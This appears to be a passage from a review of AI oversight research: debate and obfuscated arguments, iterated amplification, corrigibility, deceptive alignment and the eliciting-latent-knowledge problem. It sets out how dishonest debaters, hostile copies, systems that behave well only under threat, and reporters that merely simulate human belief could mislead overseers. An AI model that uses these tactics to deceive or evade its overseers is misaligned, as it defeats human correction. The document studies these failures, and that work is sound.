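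In the theory behind debate, each further turn adds one quantifier (∃ or ∀) to the formula for an AI critic, ∃*x* ∀*y* φ(*x*, *y*). Irving and colleagues showed that a judge who can do only a moderate amount of computation could, through such a debate, supervise answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if doing so takes an astronomical amount of time. The proof assumes perfect debaters with unlimited computing power. The only experiment in the 2018 paper used images of handwritten digits.

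Barnes and Christiano then organized debates between people, many of them about physics problems. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters made vague statements and decided later what they had meant. For AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the system as it makes each statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which cannot adapt its answer because it doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute.

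A dishonest debater could also win by exaggerating probabilities. Suppose an event has a 98 percent chance of happening, and the honest debater says 98 percent while the dishonest one says 99.99 percent. If the win goes to whoever gave the observed result the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 debates out of 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore recommended basing each debater's score on how much probability she gave the result. The dishonest debater then gains a little in 98 debates and loses a lot in the other two.

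### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described a tactic that they couldn't stop by changing the rules. A dishonest debater can build an argument so large that neither side can find the mistake in it, even though both know there must be one.

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge to codebreakers. A quick test proves that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater could argue that it is prime by dividing all the numbers that would have to be checked into ten ranges and claiming, for each range, that it contains no factor. RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, and the smaller one lies in exactly one of the ranges, so nine of her claims are true and one is false.

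The honest debater knows that one claim is false, but he can't say which without knowing roughly where the factor is. If he guesses, he has one chance in ten of being right. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen range into ten smaller ones, and the honest debater must guess again. It takes about 300 rounds to get down to single numbers, so his chance of guessing correctly every time is about one in 10³⁰⁰. Almost every debate ends with the judge confirming that some number does not divide RSA-2048.

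The honest debater also has an argument, made up of the test's result and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater can reply that the proof must contain a mistake, though she can't say where. The judge now has two long arguments, and each debater claims that the other's contains a mistake but can't locate it. Any step the judge checks will be correct if it comes from the honest argument, and almost certainly correct even if it comes from the dishonest one.

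Barnes and Christiano didn't think this case would defeat a debate. The honest debater could explain that finding factors is extremely hard, so his failure to find one proves nothing, while a mistake in a short proof should be easy to find. Their physics debates had no such clue, and for every question they studied, they thought it was possible to construct a false argument that looked like an honest one.

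A debater defending a wrong answer can pick a related subclaim that has about an even chance of being true. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer. At least one of those statements must be wrong, but it isn't obvious which. She defends each of them the same way, and after enough repetitions the mistake could be almost anywhere. Honest arguments in these debates were also long and fragile. One honest argument tree had around 30 points when less than half of it was written out. At the end of a branch, the debaters might disagree only about whether a statement was certain or 96 percent likely. Barnes and Christiano doubted that a judge could reliably make such fine distinctions.

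Checking steps at random works only for some arguments. If an argument has 10,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 100 of them has a 1 percent chance of finding the error. But if a wrong conclusion requires errors in at least a tenth of the steps, 50 checks of an argument for a wrong conclusion would find an error more than 99 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust arguments that are small enough to search for errors, or robust enough that a few errors would not overturn them. They believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind.

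Barnes and Christiano thought this limited amplification as much as debate. H's assistants might divide a question into thousands of pieces and answer all but one correctly, and the answers would still look consistent to H. She can have every piece checked, but then she loses the advantage of skipping most of them. If developers have the resources to do that, Barnes and Christiano noted, they don't need a debate, because they can have each system write out its complete argument and train a model to check every step.

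In theory, if the debaters are limited to a moderate amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class, called MA. Roughly, these are conclusions with a proof of manageable length that a checker can verify with the help of random choices.

Barnes and Christiano traced the problem to how experts know things. An experienced physicist may be rightly confident of an answer because of concepts and instincts built up over years. To convince a layperson, she has to replace them with a long chain of elementary steps, and her instincts may not help her find a mistake in that chain. An AI system could have the same difficulty justifying what it has learned from data. Barnes and Christiano suggested finding ways to directly trust what a model has learned, and Christiano later made a version of that his main research problem.

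Irving and others had raised the theoretical difficulty years earlier. The human debates added evidence that people can exploit it in ordinary language, without cryptography, though that evidence comes mostly from debates with a strict structure. The tactic also appeared in free-form debates, but a dishonest debater had so many other ways to cause confusion there that Barnes and Christiano couldn't say how much this tactic contributed.

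### Prover-estimator debate

An obvious response is to make debaters write out everything. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with moderate computation even if the dishonest one uses vastly more. But the debater must produce the entire argument in a form people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may be able to check a computation in relatively few steps even when the version people can follow is too long to write down. For the software change, the system would have to document every piece of code so thoroughly that the text already answered any objection.

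Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the recursion and changed what the second debater has to do. The prover, Alice, answers a question and divides her argument into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, doesn't have to find her mistake. He only states how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to find a mistake in his probabilities. The debate runs as follows:

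1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also lists the subclaims that support her answer.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The program draws a set of true and false subclaims at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out what answer to the question they imply. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
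5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate continues with that subclaim as the new question. In the last round, human judgment replaces the random draw.

With RSA-2048, Alice says that the number is prime and lists her ten ranges. Bob says there is no chance that it is prime. He adds that exactly one range contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one, so each of her subclaims is 90 percent likely. These statements agree with each other, so Alice wins nothing by comparing them. Suppose she picks a range, says that 90 percent is too low, and a judge could settle the matter at once. Nine times out of ten she would gain 0.1, and one time out of ten she would lose 0.9:

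0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

To do better, she would have to know where the factor is. Now that neither of them can find the flaw, Bob wins.

The same rule can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose all ten steps of her argument are correct, and Bob claims that exactly one is wrong but he can't say which. He again gives each step a 90 percent chance of being correct. Alice can pick any step and show that his estimate was too low, but only by 10 percentage points, even though he rejected a conclusion that was certainly true. When a conclusion depends on many steps all being correct, Bob can be badly wrong about it while being only slightly wrong about each step.

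Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the argument is stable. Suppose each subclaim's truth value changes with probability at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε. If an argument has ten steps that must all be true, ρ is 10. This is because a 10 percent chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certainly false, as Bob's answer showed.

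Accumulated evidence is more stable than a chain of steps, which becomes more fragile with every step. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most studies support it. To remove the majority, Bob has to cast doubt on 100 of the 400. If he spreads the doubt evenly, each of the 400 has a one in four chance of being overturned, so ρ is 4. It would still be 4 with 6,000 studies in the same proportion.

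The main theorem has two parts. Let *d* be the number of levels in the argument. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can expect to earn at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

whatever Bob does. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so when she finally catches him in a false probability, the gain outweighs all her earlier losses. The other part holds for any argument, stable or not. Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who keeps her average earnings to at most

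P(Alice is correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a margin that shrinks as Bob uses more computation. Alice therefore earns the most by answering correctly, and developers can tell from her earnings whether training has worked. When she has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even if they are right, so an error in the assumption about stability costs usefulness rather than safety.

The gain in efficiency depends on ρ. With ten subclaims per level and five levels, a naive debater who picks subclaims at random would need about 100,000 debates to find a single flaw. If ρ is 4, the number falls to about a thousand. If the argument is a plain chain, ρ is 10 and there is no gain. Bob's work also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims, so Alice can make only a few at a time.

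The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists and doesn't need much more computing power than Alice, but it doesn't show that training will find him. The proof builds him by repeatedly comparing his probabilities with the correct answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter. An early version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three of the later paper's six authors found and corrected it, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026.

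The protocol only partly answers the 2020 objection. A dishonest system can no longer win by hiding its mistake, but an honest one still loses if the only argument it can find is long and fragile. Mathematical proofs are like this, and so is much careful reasoning about plans in which every part has to work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and use the protocol for the rest. They do not know whether the important questions can be divided this way. They also assume that human judgment at the bottom of the tree is sound, so the debate would not correct a mistake that people make consistently.

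Simpler debates between language models have shown some promise, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to train language models with this protocol. In software, they expect Alice to supply enough tests that her code is probably right even if Bob distrusts each test. Bob would have to learn to judge where bugs are likely without being able to find them. Experienced programmers can often do this from the structure of the code.

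## Would a system stay aligned through many rounds of training?

The inductive argument for iterated amplification assumes that amplification and distillation each preserve alignment. In the spring of 2018, in *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed.

Ordinary mistakes are enough to cause trouble, because a large team has many chances to make them. Suppose a task has 1,000 pieces, and an assistant gets each one right 99 percent of the time. If every piece has to be right and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole task succeeds is

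0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 4 in 100,000. The next system then learns from the team, errors included. Christiano was thinking of something worse than a slip in arithmetic: an assistant that does what its user wants almost every time and occasionally works against her. In October 2016 he warned that the chance of such a failure could approach 1 after several rounds, even if it started out exponentially small.

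### Voting

His remedy, which he called reliability amplification, was to replace each assistant with several copies that check one another. In the simplest version, three copies answer a yes-or-no question and the majority wins. If each copy is wrong with probability ε, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3ε² − 2ε³

If three copies vote and each is wrong 10 percent of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. Having three of these groups vote lowers the rate to about 0.23 percent and uses nine copies. For the task with 1,000 pieces, where each copy is wrong 1 percent of the time, one vote on each piece raises the chance of success from almost nothing to 74 percent, and a second round of voting raises it to 99.97 percent.

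The informal note *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* cites MAKER, an experiment in which language models used voting to complete a million steps without an error. But MAKER used deterministic checks, and H has none for a question like which transit system a city should build.

Such questions may also have many acceptable answers. Suppose 99 of 100 possible answers are good, and each copy picks one at random. Two copies with good answers will rarely have the same one, so unless they can recognize each other's answers as good, voting cannot reduce the error rate below 1 percent. Christiano therefore had the three copies talk first, then had each propose an action and vote for every proposal it approved of. For plans with several steps, the copies would also have to agree on a plan that all of them understand. Otherwise, once the group takes the first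 step of one copy's plan, only that copy knows how to continue, and the others cannot take over if it fails.

The arithmetic also depends on the errors being independent, which is doubtful for copies of one network trained on the same data. Suppose each copy still fails 10 percent of the time, but on 5 percent of questions all the copies fail together. One vote then lowers the error rate only to about 5.8 percent, and further voting can't lower it below 5 percent.

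Deliberate errors are worse, because a hostile copy can present a bad proposal persuasively, or swing the vote toward whichever honest proposal has a flaw that the other two copies haven't noticed. Those two can resist if they are about as clever as the hostile copy, but Christiano said his scheme fails outright against a much more powerful adversary. The vote also gives no protection if all the copies share a harmful aim.

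Checking also takes time that the copies could have spent on the task, so each round of reliability amplification costs some capability. Let Δ be the capability it costs and *R* the factor by which it reduces failures. Let Δ′ be the capability gained in a round of ordinary amplification and *R*′ the factor by which that round increases failures. The two can be combined into a system that improves in both respects if

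Δ′ / log *R*′ > Δ / log *R*

For example, if a round of ordinary amplification makes failure 100 times as likely and a round of checking makes it a tenth as likely, each round of amplification needs two rounds of checking. Amplification is then worthwhile only if each round adds more than twice the capability lost in one round of checking. Christiano thought this condition was plausible but "definitely not a sure thing". He thought the problem would be milder for systems trained on approval than for systems trained to imitate. If the overseer gives a wildly wrong score 1 percent of the time, the expected score changes by only about 0.01, so a terrible action still gets a very low expected score.

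### Questions that cause failure every time

Voting works only if a copy that fails on a question would probably get it right on another try. If some question makes each copy fail 90 percent of the time, a majority vote of three copies will fail 97 percent of the time. People have such weaknesses too. A threat, a trick or an argument that is more convincing than it should be may mislead almost anyone, and a system trained to imitate people or win their approval will inherit these weaknesses.

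Christiano called the attempt to remove these weaknesses security amplification. He measured security by how hard it is to find an input that causes a failure, and wanted each round to multiply that difficulty. If each round doubled it, ten rounds would make such an input about a thousand times as hard to find.

He proposed keeping any one assistant from seeing the whole input. Suppose an assistant fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". A team of copies of the assistant could give each word to a different copy, and other copies could work out the meaning by asking those copies questions. No copy would read the whole phrase, so an attacker would have to get the team to produce it on its own. The team could handle a dangerously persuasive argument similarly, by checking whether each conclusion follows from its premises without any copy reading the whole argument.

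One critic responding to the prize offer pointed out that such a team, if it is flexible enough to be useful, can probably carry out any computation. An attacker could then send it an input that amounts to a program, which the copies would run piece by piece without any of them seeing enough to detect the attack. Dividing up the input would therefore protect the individual copies but not the team. Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible, but that dividing up the input could not work on its own.

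### Aligned parts and the whole

Yudkowsky made an objection that would apply even if no assistant ever made a mistake. MIRI published his *Challenges to Christiano's Capability Amplification Proposal* in May 2018, with Christiano's replies inserted between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky compared the team of assistants to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces sensible Chinese replies by following written rules. If someone outside asks in Chinese what the person inside would like for dinner, the reply doesn't depend on that person's taste in food. Similarly, a thousand decent people could operate the parts of a machine without their decency affecting what the machine does.

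Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that is hard to explain to anyone who doesn't know calculus. Suppose each member of the team starts out knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and works for only one day. Yudkowsky didn't see how such people could invent the method unless they were blindly carrying out the steps of a more intelligent program. In that case, none of them would understand the method, so none of them could tell whether the program was using it for good or ill.

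Christiano agreed that a system of aligned parts can be unaligned, but he thought misalignment results from a search for actions that serve the wrong goal. He hoped to start with weak agents that do no such searching, combine them into a more capable team without adding a harmful search, and repeat. He conceded that if the team did end up running such a search, "we're back to square one".

The disagreement therefore depended on whether people can divide up difficult thinking so that each piece is still meaningful to the person doing it. Christiano proposed finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. The film-review and book-summary experiments are slightly relevant, because they showed that people who each judge a fragment in good faith can approve a false conclusion. But that is a loss of accuracy, and nothing in those teams was pursuing an aim of its own,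 so the experiments neither support nor weaken Yudkowsky's main claim.

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Armstrong describes how such an aim might get in. He compares H in the later rounds to a king with all-seeing ministers. H cannot follow the details, so her assistants summarize the situation and predict what each policy would do. By choosing what to include, they can lead her to almost any decision without saying anything false. A bias they all share would be enough to cause this, even if they did not conspire.

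Her own working habits could create that bias. Suppose H asks several assistants for a plan and stops as soon as she sees one she likes. The next system learns from this team, so it learns to produce plans that win her over quickly. After a few more rounds, Armstrong argued, the assistants will be expert at persuading her, and she will rely on them to tell her whether anything is wrong. If she starts to look for corrupted assistants, she will favor those that appear uncorrupted, and some of these may just be good at hiding their corruption. H might also deliberately have her assistants learn to manipulate the people who will oversee later rounds if she distrusts them, perhaps believing this was right.

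Armstrong put part of this to Christiano, who clarified what he meant by preserving alignment. Each system must avoid harmful actions and judge its successor in a way that ensures the successor will do both. Armstrong accepted that this property would pass from one system to the next if the first system had it, but he found it much less intuitive than the claim that a nice system can check whether another is nice. He suspected that any such property would be either too narrow to guarantee good behavior or so complete that anyone who could specify it would already have solved the problem. He allowed that a few rounds might be useful if people used moderately amplified assistants to work out what humans value and then stopped.

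### Copying a person

Yudkowsky found imitation the most interesting idea in the proposal. An exact copy of a trustworthy person is as trustworthy as she is, which is not true of a system trained to win her approval. He illustrated the advantage with a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Anyone can test whether the program works, and a developer can train an AI system to write programs that pass the test. But a program could pass and also make the computer's memory chips send out cell-phone signals. Testing that a program solves cubes and does nothing else is much harder. An exact imitation of an honest programmer would avoid this problem, because it would put into the program only what she would have.

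Real imitations are inexact, and their safety depends on the kind of error. Yudkowsky thought that an imitation of Christiano that differed from him only in being slightly less intelligent would be nearly as safe as he is. An imitation that people can't distinguish from him would offer no such assurance, because it might contain harmful additions they can't detect.

Yudkowsky also thought that close imitation would require a more powerful system than the one the imitation was supposed to help build. For a program, playing Go so much like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku that a scholar couldn't tell the difference is harder than beating him. He argued that a system that could convincingly imitate people at work for a whole day would therefore already be dangerous, and that developers would need some other way to make it safe before the first round of amplification.

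Language models learned to imitate human writing, including conversation, well before they could match experts at most kinds of work, so useful imitation arrived earlier than his argument suggests. Their success is weaker evidence about safety, because convincing text is the kind of imitation he said would guarantee nothing.

Christiano considered exact imitation implausible. He instead wanted a more capable overseer to examine how the new system reached its answer, possibly with the help of a second model that shares part of the new system's network and learns to explain its reasoning. He called this informed oversight. It would have to catch the hidden cell-phone signals, for example. He also needed a way to ensure the system would not fail disastrously on some rare input. If Yudkowsky could convince him that either was impossible, he wrote, "I'll be largely convinced that I'm doomed."

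Christiano had earlier suggested that developers might prevent such rare failures by training about a million different predictors of human behavior, in the hope that at least one was honest, and consulting a real person whenever the predictors disagreed. Yudkowsky objected that this would take a million times the resources. Christiano agreed that this was too much, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal. He replied that there might be less demanding ways to do it, but that he had become pessimistic about the idea anyway.

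Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme would work only for someone who already had an aligned superintelligence. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use, because few other ideas addressed any part of the problem directly. Christiano accepted most of the difficulties as real. He thought MIRI would run into them in its own research too and was putting off dealing with them.

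### Wanting to be corrected

In *Corrigibility* (June 2017), Christiano gives a reason to expect small errors to shrink from round to round. He calls an agent corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right system, fix their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. An agent that pursues a user's long-term values may fail this test even if it has those values exactly right, because it might take power from her to serve her better.

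Most agents prefer successors that share their own preferences, so they pass on any mistakes in those preferences. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share its user's preferences, and even if it understands these imperfectly, it can work out that the user would want it to understand them better. Christiano concluded that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that a system that starts close enough to being corrigible will become more so. He compared a series of such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, rather than along a balance beam.

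To see how much this would help, suppose each round of training adds one unit of error to a system's idea of what its user wants. Without correction, the error reaches 100 units after 100 rounds. If each system also helps its user remove a tenth of the accumulated error, the total never exceeds 10 units, because at that level a round removes as much as it adds. This requires that a system with 10 units of error still helps its user correct it. Christiano stated the same condition less formally. He admitted that some small changes to a mind would destroy its corrigibility, but expected people to be able to design agents for which such changes are unlikely.

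He also thought corrigibility would be easy to learn. An agent doesn't need a detailed model of human values to predict that its user will object if it lies to her or ignores the off switch. He argued that it is easier to recognize a deceptive plan than to devise one, so an agent clever enough to deceive its user should be clever enough to predict that she would disapprove. Its predictions of her reactions should also improve as it becomes more capable.

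Yudkowsky agreed that corrigibility might have a simple core but doubted that training would find it. He thought deference was unnatural for a mind, like a permanent belief that 51 is prime in an otherwise rational intelligence. Such a mind could exist, but most ways of making it smarter would also remove the belief. He imagined raising a person to defer to aliens who eat babies. She might defer sincerely for years, but if she became far more intelligent and thought through her own values, they would give her no reason to continue. Natural selection had likewise failed to make humans want what it selected for. Christiano answered that corrigibility would be part of how the system reasons, because people would have supervised the steps of its reasoning, rather than a principle the system stops to consider and might reject.

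Armstrong doubted that corrigibility would help when a user's values are inconsistent, since an assistant that keeps her informed also influences which values she ends up endorsing. Christiano didn't see why inconsistent values in particular would be a problem. Others have since accepted the idea of the basin but argued that training a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences won't get it into the basin. They would make corrigibility the system's only goal.

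Both sides still rely on arguments rather than tests. A test would have to measure whether each system in a series was more willing to accept correction than the last, and willingness is hard to measure. Training can reward a system for accepting a correction, but it cannot directly score its reason for doing so.

### Behaving well for another reason

That difficulty affects every distillation step. The new system learns from examples of what the team does or approves of, and more than one motive may produce the same behavior on those examples. Christiano imagined aliens who let humans evolve in a simulation to obtain a mathematician. They keep only the humans who solve the problems the aliens set, and after several generations every human does so. But the humans may be working only because they believe they will die otherwise, and the aliens could not tell from the solutions that the humans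 would behave quite differently if they saw a chance to escape.

Christiano called this one of the most likely reasons that aligning prosaic AI might prove impossible. He narrowed the problem to catastrophes that a system causes intentionally, since iterated amplification does not aim to prevent those caused by honest incompetence. He also did not need the new system to match the team exactly. Yudkowsky expected trained networks to contain odd flaws that a powerful search would find, however much computing power developers used. Christiano replied that developers could keep training on unusual cases as they came up, as long as the system never did anything irreversible in the meantime. The system would have to leave a wide margin around catastrophic actions, which might be much easier than getting every answer right.

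In February 2018 he described three approaches to this narrower problem. In one, adversarial training, an opponent searches for inputs that make the system fail, and developers add them to its training. The opponent has to find these failures before they happen in real use. Suppose the *N*th failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The twentieth then takes twelve days and the fortieth about 35,000 years, but a system in use all over the world may come across the fortieth much sooner. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which came out of research at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance, explores an easier task for the opponent. The opponent only has to describe the kind of situation in which the system would do something unacceptable, without producing an example.

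Verification would prove that no input leads to catastrophe, but this requires a precise definition of catastrophe, which nobody has. Christiano suggested replacing the definition with a slow but trusted model of the overseer, and proving that the fast new system never does anything the slow model would reject. Each proven system could then help supply the trusted model for the next round, but developers would still need some other reason to trust the first one.

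Transparency means examining the network to find out why it behaves as it does. Christiano thought this was more promising for detecting hostile behavior than for detecting mistakes. A system needs intelligence to work against its users, and training develops only the parts of a network that do something during training. So the parts that would later turn the system against its users should already be active on ordinary examples, where people could look for them. But if developers train the system until the signs of trouble disappear, any problems that remain may be ones they can't recognize. Christiano advised developers to treat any sign of trouble as a near miss and rethink the project.

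All three approaches work better if the overseer is much more capable than the system it is checking, and Christiano counted on amplification to provide such an overseer. The team can check the new system because it has trustworthy assistants, and it can trust them because an earlier team checked them. If one team misses a failure, every assistant on the next team will have it.

Adversarial training is the approach researchers have tested most directly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, described its attempt in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). A language model continued stories, and a second model, called a classifier, was supposed to reject any continuation in which someone gets hurt. People looked for injuries the classifier missed, some using software that helped them find promising wording, and the researchers trained the classifier on what they found.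 Afterwards, people took about twice as long to find a new failure, but they could still find one. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler, who worked on the experiment, relates it to a division of the alignment problem that he credits to Christiano. One half is judging whether an action is good, and the other is making sure the system never does anything catastrophic. The experiment addressed the second half, on a task where people had little trouble with the first.

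*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, argues that the assistants have such weaknesses too, and that the system they supervise may learn to exploit them. It rates this risk as high for recursive reward modeling and debate, where the new system gains by fooling its judges, and lower for plain imitation, which gives a system little reason to look for its supervisor's weaknesses. These ratings count against the approval-based training that Christiano preferred, though they are judgments, not measurements.

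Some people now apply the inductive argument to existing language models. They consider a model such as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus aligned and would have it help train and monitor a slightly more capable successor. This gives the induction an existing model to start from, which it lacked in 2018. However, the main evidence that the model is aligned is its good behavior, which Christiano's mathematicians also showed.

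## Why did Christiano turn to eliciting latent knowledge?

After Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, he told readers that he had left mainly to work on theoretical questions in alignment. He had always expected to return to theory, and would probably have done so sooner if Geoffrey Irving's departure had not left him managing the alignment team. When a reader asked about his own research, he said it had moved from approval-directed agents and informed oversight to iterated amplification, and then to "getting a clear picture of the limits of iterated amplification". He was still proud of the 2014 post on approval-directed agents, but said he had not really understood at the time where the difficulties were.

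By the end of 2021, Christiano thought the worst of these limits would remain even if amplification and debate worked exactly as intended. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explained this view and set out ARC's new research problem. His critics had pressed hardest on a different concern, with Armstrong and Yudkowsky doubting that the trained systems would stay aligned.

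### Facts that no subquestion reaches

In amplification, each piece of a task has to be something the current AI system can do. Christiano told Filan that learning from data doesn't fit this pattern, which is why subquestions can't recover a fact like the height of the Eiffel Tower. A huge team of people could in principle divide up a network's training data, read all of it and draw their own conclusions, but the trained network can't do those tasks. It has the height stored in its weights and may not be able to look it up.

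A fact like the height of a tower causes no problem, because anyone can check it. But a network can also learn things that nobody has written down, such as which phrasing gets a reply to an email. If the system learns such things from data and the overseer's team doesn't, the team falls behind however many copies it includes, and the inductive argument for safety no longer holds. The team can't judge plans that rely on what it doesn't know, and limiting the system to what the team knows would make it uncompetitive.

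Christiano hoped to separate what a network knows from what it does with that knowledge. He described a deliberately simple system that stores facts, applies rules to derive new ones, and then looks for an action it has concluded will lead to someone pressing its reward button. Amplification could deal with this system by having people reward it for reporting its conclusions instead of for getting the button pressed. Someone who had seen everything it derived in the first *n* − 1 steps could judge whether step *n* followed. People could then choose actions by reading the system's predictions.

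This works only if the system's conclusions are in terms that people understand. In 2021 Christiano spent months on the case where they are not. Suppose a model represents the world as atoms bouncing around. It can easily search for the action that leaves the fewest atoms in a room, but it has no direct way to search for the action that leaves people happy. It can predict what a person would say about happiness, but if developers use those predictions to choose actions, they may get actions that put happy faces on camera regardless of what is happening off camera.

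### A reference manual for the overseer

Christiano had published an essay called *Inaccessible information* in 2020, and he also proposed a repair for amplification, called imitative generalization. Gradient descent would write a reference manual for people to use, where ordinary training would adjust a network that acts by itself. The procedure has four steps:

1. A program proposes a manual.
2. People assume that someone well-meaning wrote it, and use it to do a task with known answers, such as predicting the next word of a web page. They may have AI assistants, and a model can learn to predict what they would answer with any given manual, so that they don't have to try every one.
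3. Gradient descent changes the manual in whatever way improves the predictions.
4. People use the finished manual for the tasks they care about.

A manual that gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 330 meters will do better than one that gives 200, because people who rely on it will make better guesses about what web pages contain. A manual also loses points if people find it implausible to begin with. If *Z* is the manual, the search looks for the one with the highest value of

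P(*Z*) × P(data | *Z*)

where both probabilities are the ones people would assign. The facts come from gradient descent, but people decide what to do with them. Christiano hoped that this would help against scheming systems too. A system that schemes must contain the knowledge in the manual as well as the scheme, so the manual might be smaller and easier for training to find. He said it was very unclear whether this could be made to work.

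Christiano was sure that a manual written in ordinary text would be too limited. A network might contain a simulation described by a billion numbers. At 400 to a page, those numbers would fill 2.5 million pages, and finding the right pages is much harder than adjusting a billion weights. Skills are also awkward to write down. An image classifier may have learned that a certain kind of curve usually belongs to a book. Describing this in words would take much more space than the network uses to store it, and a classifier has a great many such associations.

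A bigger manual would not be enough either, because a person given the whole simulation could say where the atoms would be but not where the people would be. She would need a translation from the simulation's terms into her own.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues illustrated the translation problem with a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. The system runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the diamond on camera but doesn't know how to work the machinery. The system's predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. A reward model learns from people's ratings of these videos, and the system carries out whichever sequence the reward model scores highest.

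Some highly rated plans keep the thief out, but others let him take the diamond and leave a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the camera. The owner can add cameras, but a clever enough plan may fool all of them. The predictor must somehow take the picture into account to predict that the camera will still show a diamond. Christiano and colleagues call information like this, which a model uses but does not report, latent knowledge.

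Christiano and his colleagues considered adding a reporter, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train it is on cases where people are sure of the answer. A weak AI system could run the vault, so that any tampering would be clumsy and easy to spot. Developers would then hope the reporter also answers honestly when a stronger system runs the vault.

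At least two reporters would pass this training. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond and translates it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and reports that.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
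| The vault keeps the thief out | Yes | Yes |
| The thief visibly takes the diamond | No | No |
| The thief takes the diamond and leaves a perfect picture in front of the camera | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like those in the top two rows, where both reporters get full marks. Mistakes in the data favor the human simulator. If people mislabel one case in a hundred, the human simulator repeats their mistakes and is marked right in those cases, while the direct translator answers correctly and is marked wrong. Christiano and colleagues set labeling mistakes aside because they could not guarantee an honest reporter even with perfect labels.

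### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues worked on the problem by playing a game on paper. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker then describes a world in which that training produces a bad reporter, including how the predictor works, how people reason and what gradient descent finds. The world can be improbable, as long as it is consistent. If the builder can't find a contradiction in it, she has to propose something else.

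In most rounds, the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables whose probabilities depend on one another. Real neural networks are messier, but Christiano and colleagues argued that a good training method should also work on a predictor this tidy.

The breaker has to come up with a case in which a model gives a clearly wrong answer to a plain question, despite having the information to answer correctly. A plain question is one like where the diamond is, rather than whether an unfamiliar form of life has moral value. Christiano and colleagues thought plain questions might be enough for safety, because if AI systems keep people alive, well and free of manipulation, those people can leave the harder questions to their wiser future selves.

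In one early round, the builder has a person run the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result herself. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and she exploits one of them. An observer checks for three others, finds no sign of them and decides that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer will be wrong, and training on her label will correct it. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who considers all 100 weaknesses. This reporter passes every test, but it will miss an attack based on physics that people don't know.

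### The counterexample to AI-assisted labeling

The builder can then use debate, amplification or recursive reward modeling to train AI assistants who teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods succeed completely, so the assistants do science as well as their abilities and budget allow and report the results honestly. People can now devise attacks that use the new physics and label them correctly. The thorough observer knows only the old physics, so a reporter that simulates her fails on these attacks.

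The breaker's reply has five steps:

1. Gradient descent gave the predictor its knowledge by changing weights until the predictions improved. The assistants teach people through arguments, experiments and hypotheses that people can follow. Nobody has a reason to think that both processes will reach the same knowledge for the same amount of computation.
2. It may therefore cost far more to train assistants who can teach people everything the predictor knows than it cost to train the predictor. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might be much more expensive than a better AlphaFold.
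3. To remain competitive, developers can spend only a little more than they would on an unaligned system. When that budget runs out, people understand more than they used to, but less than the predictor.
4. Training may then produce a reporter that reasons as well as possible within this improved human understanding. As far as people and their assistants can tell, all of its answers are right.
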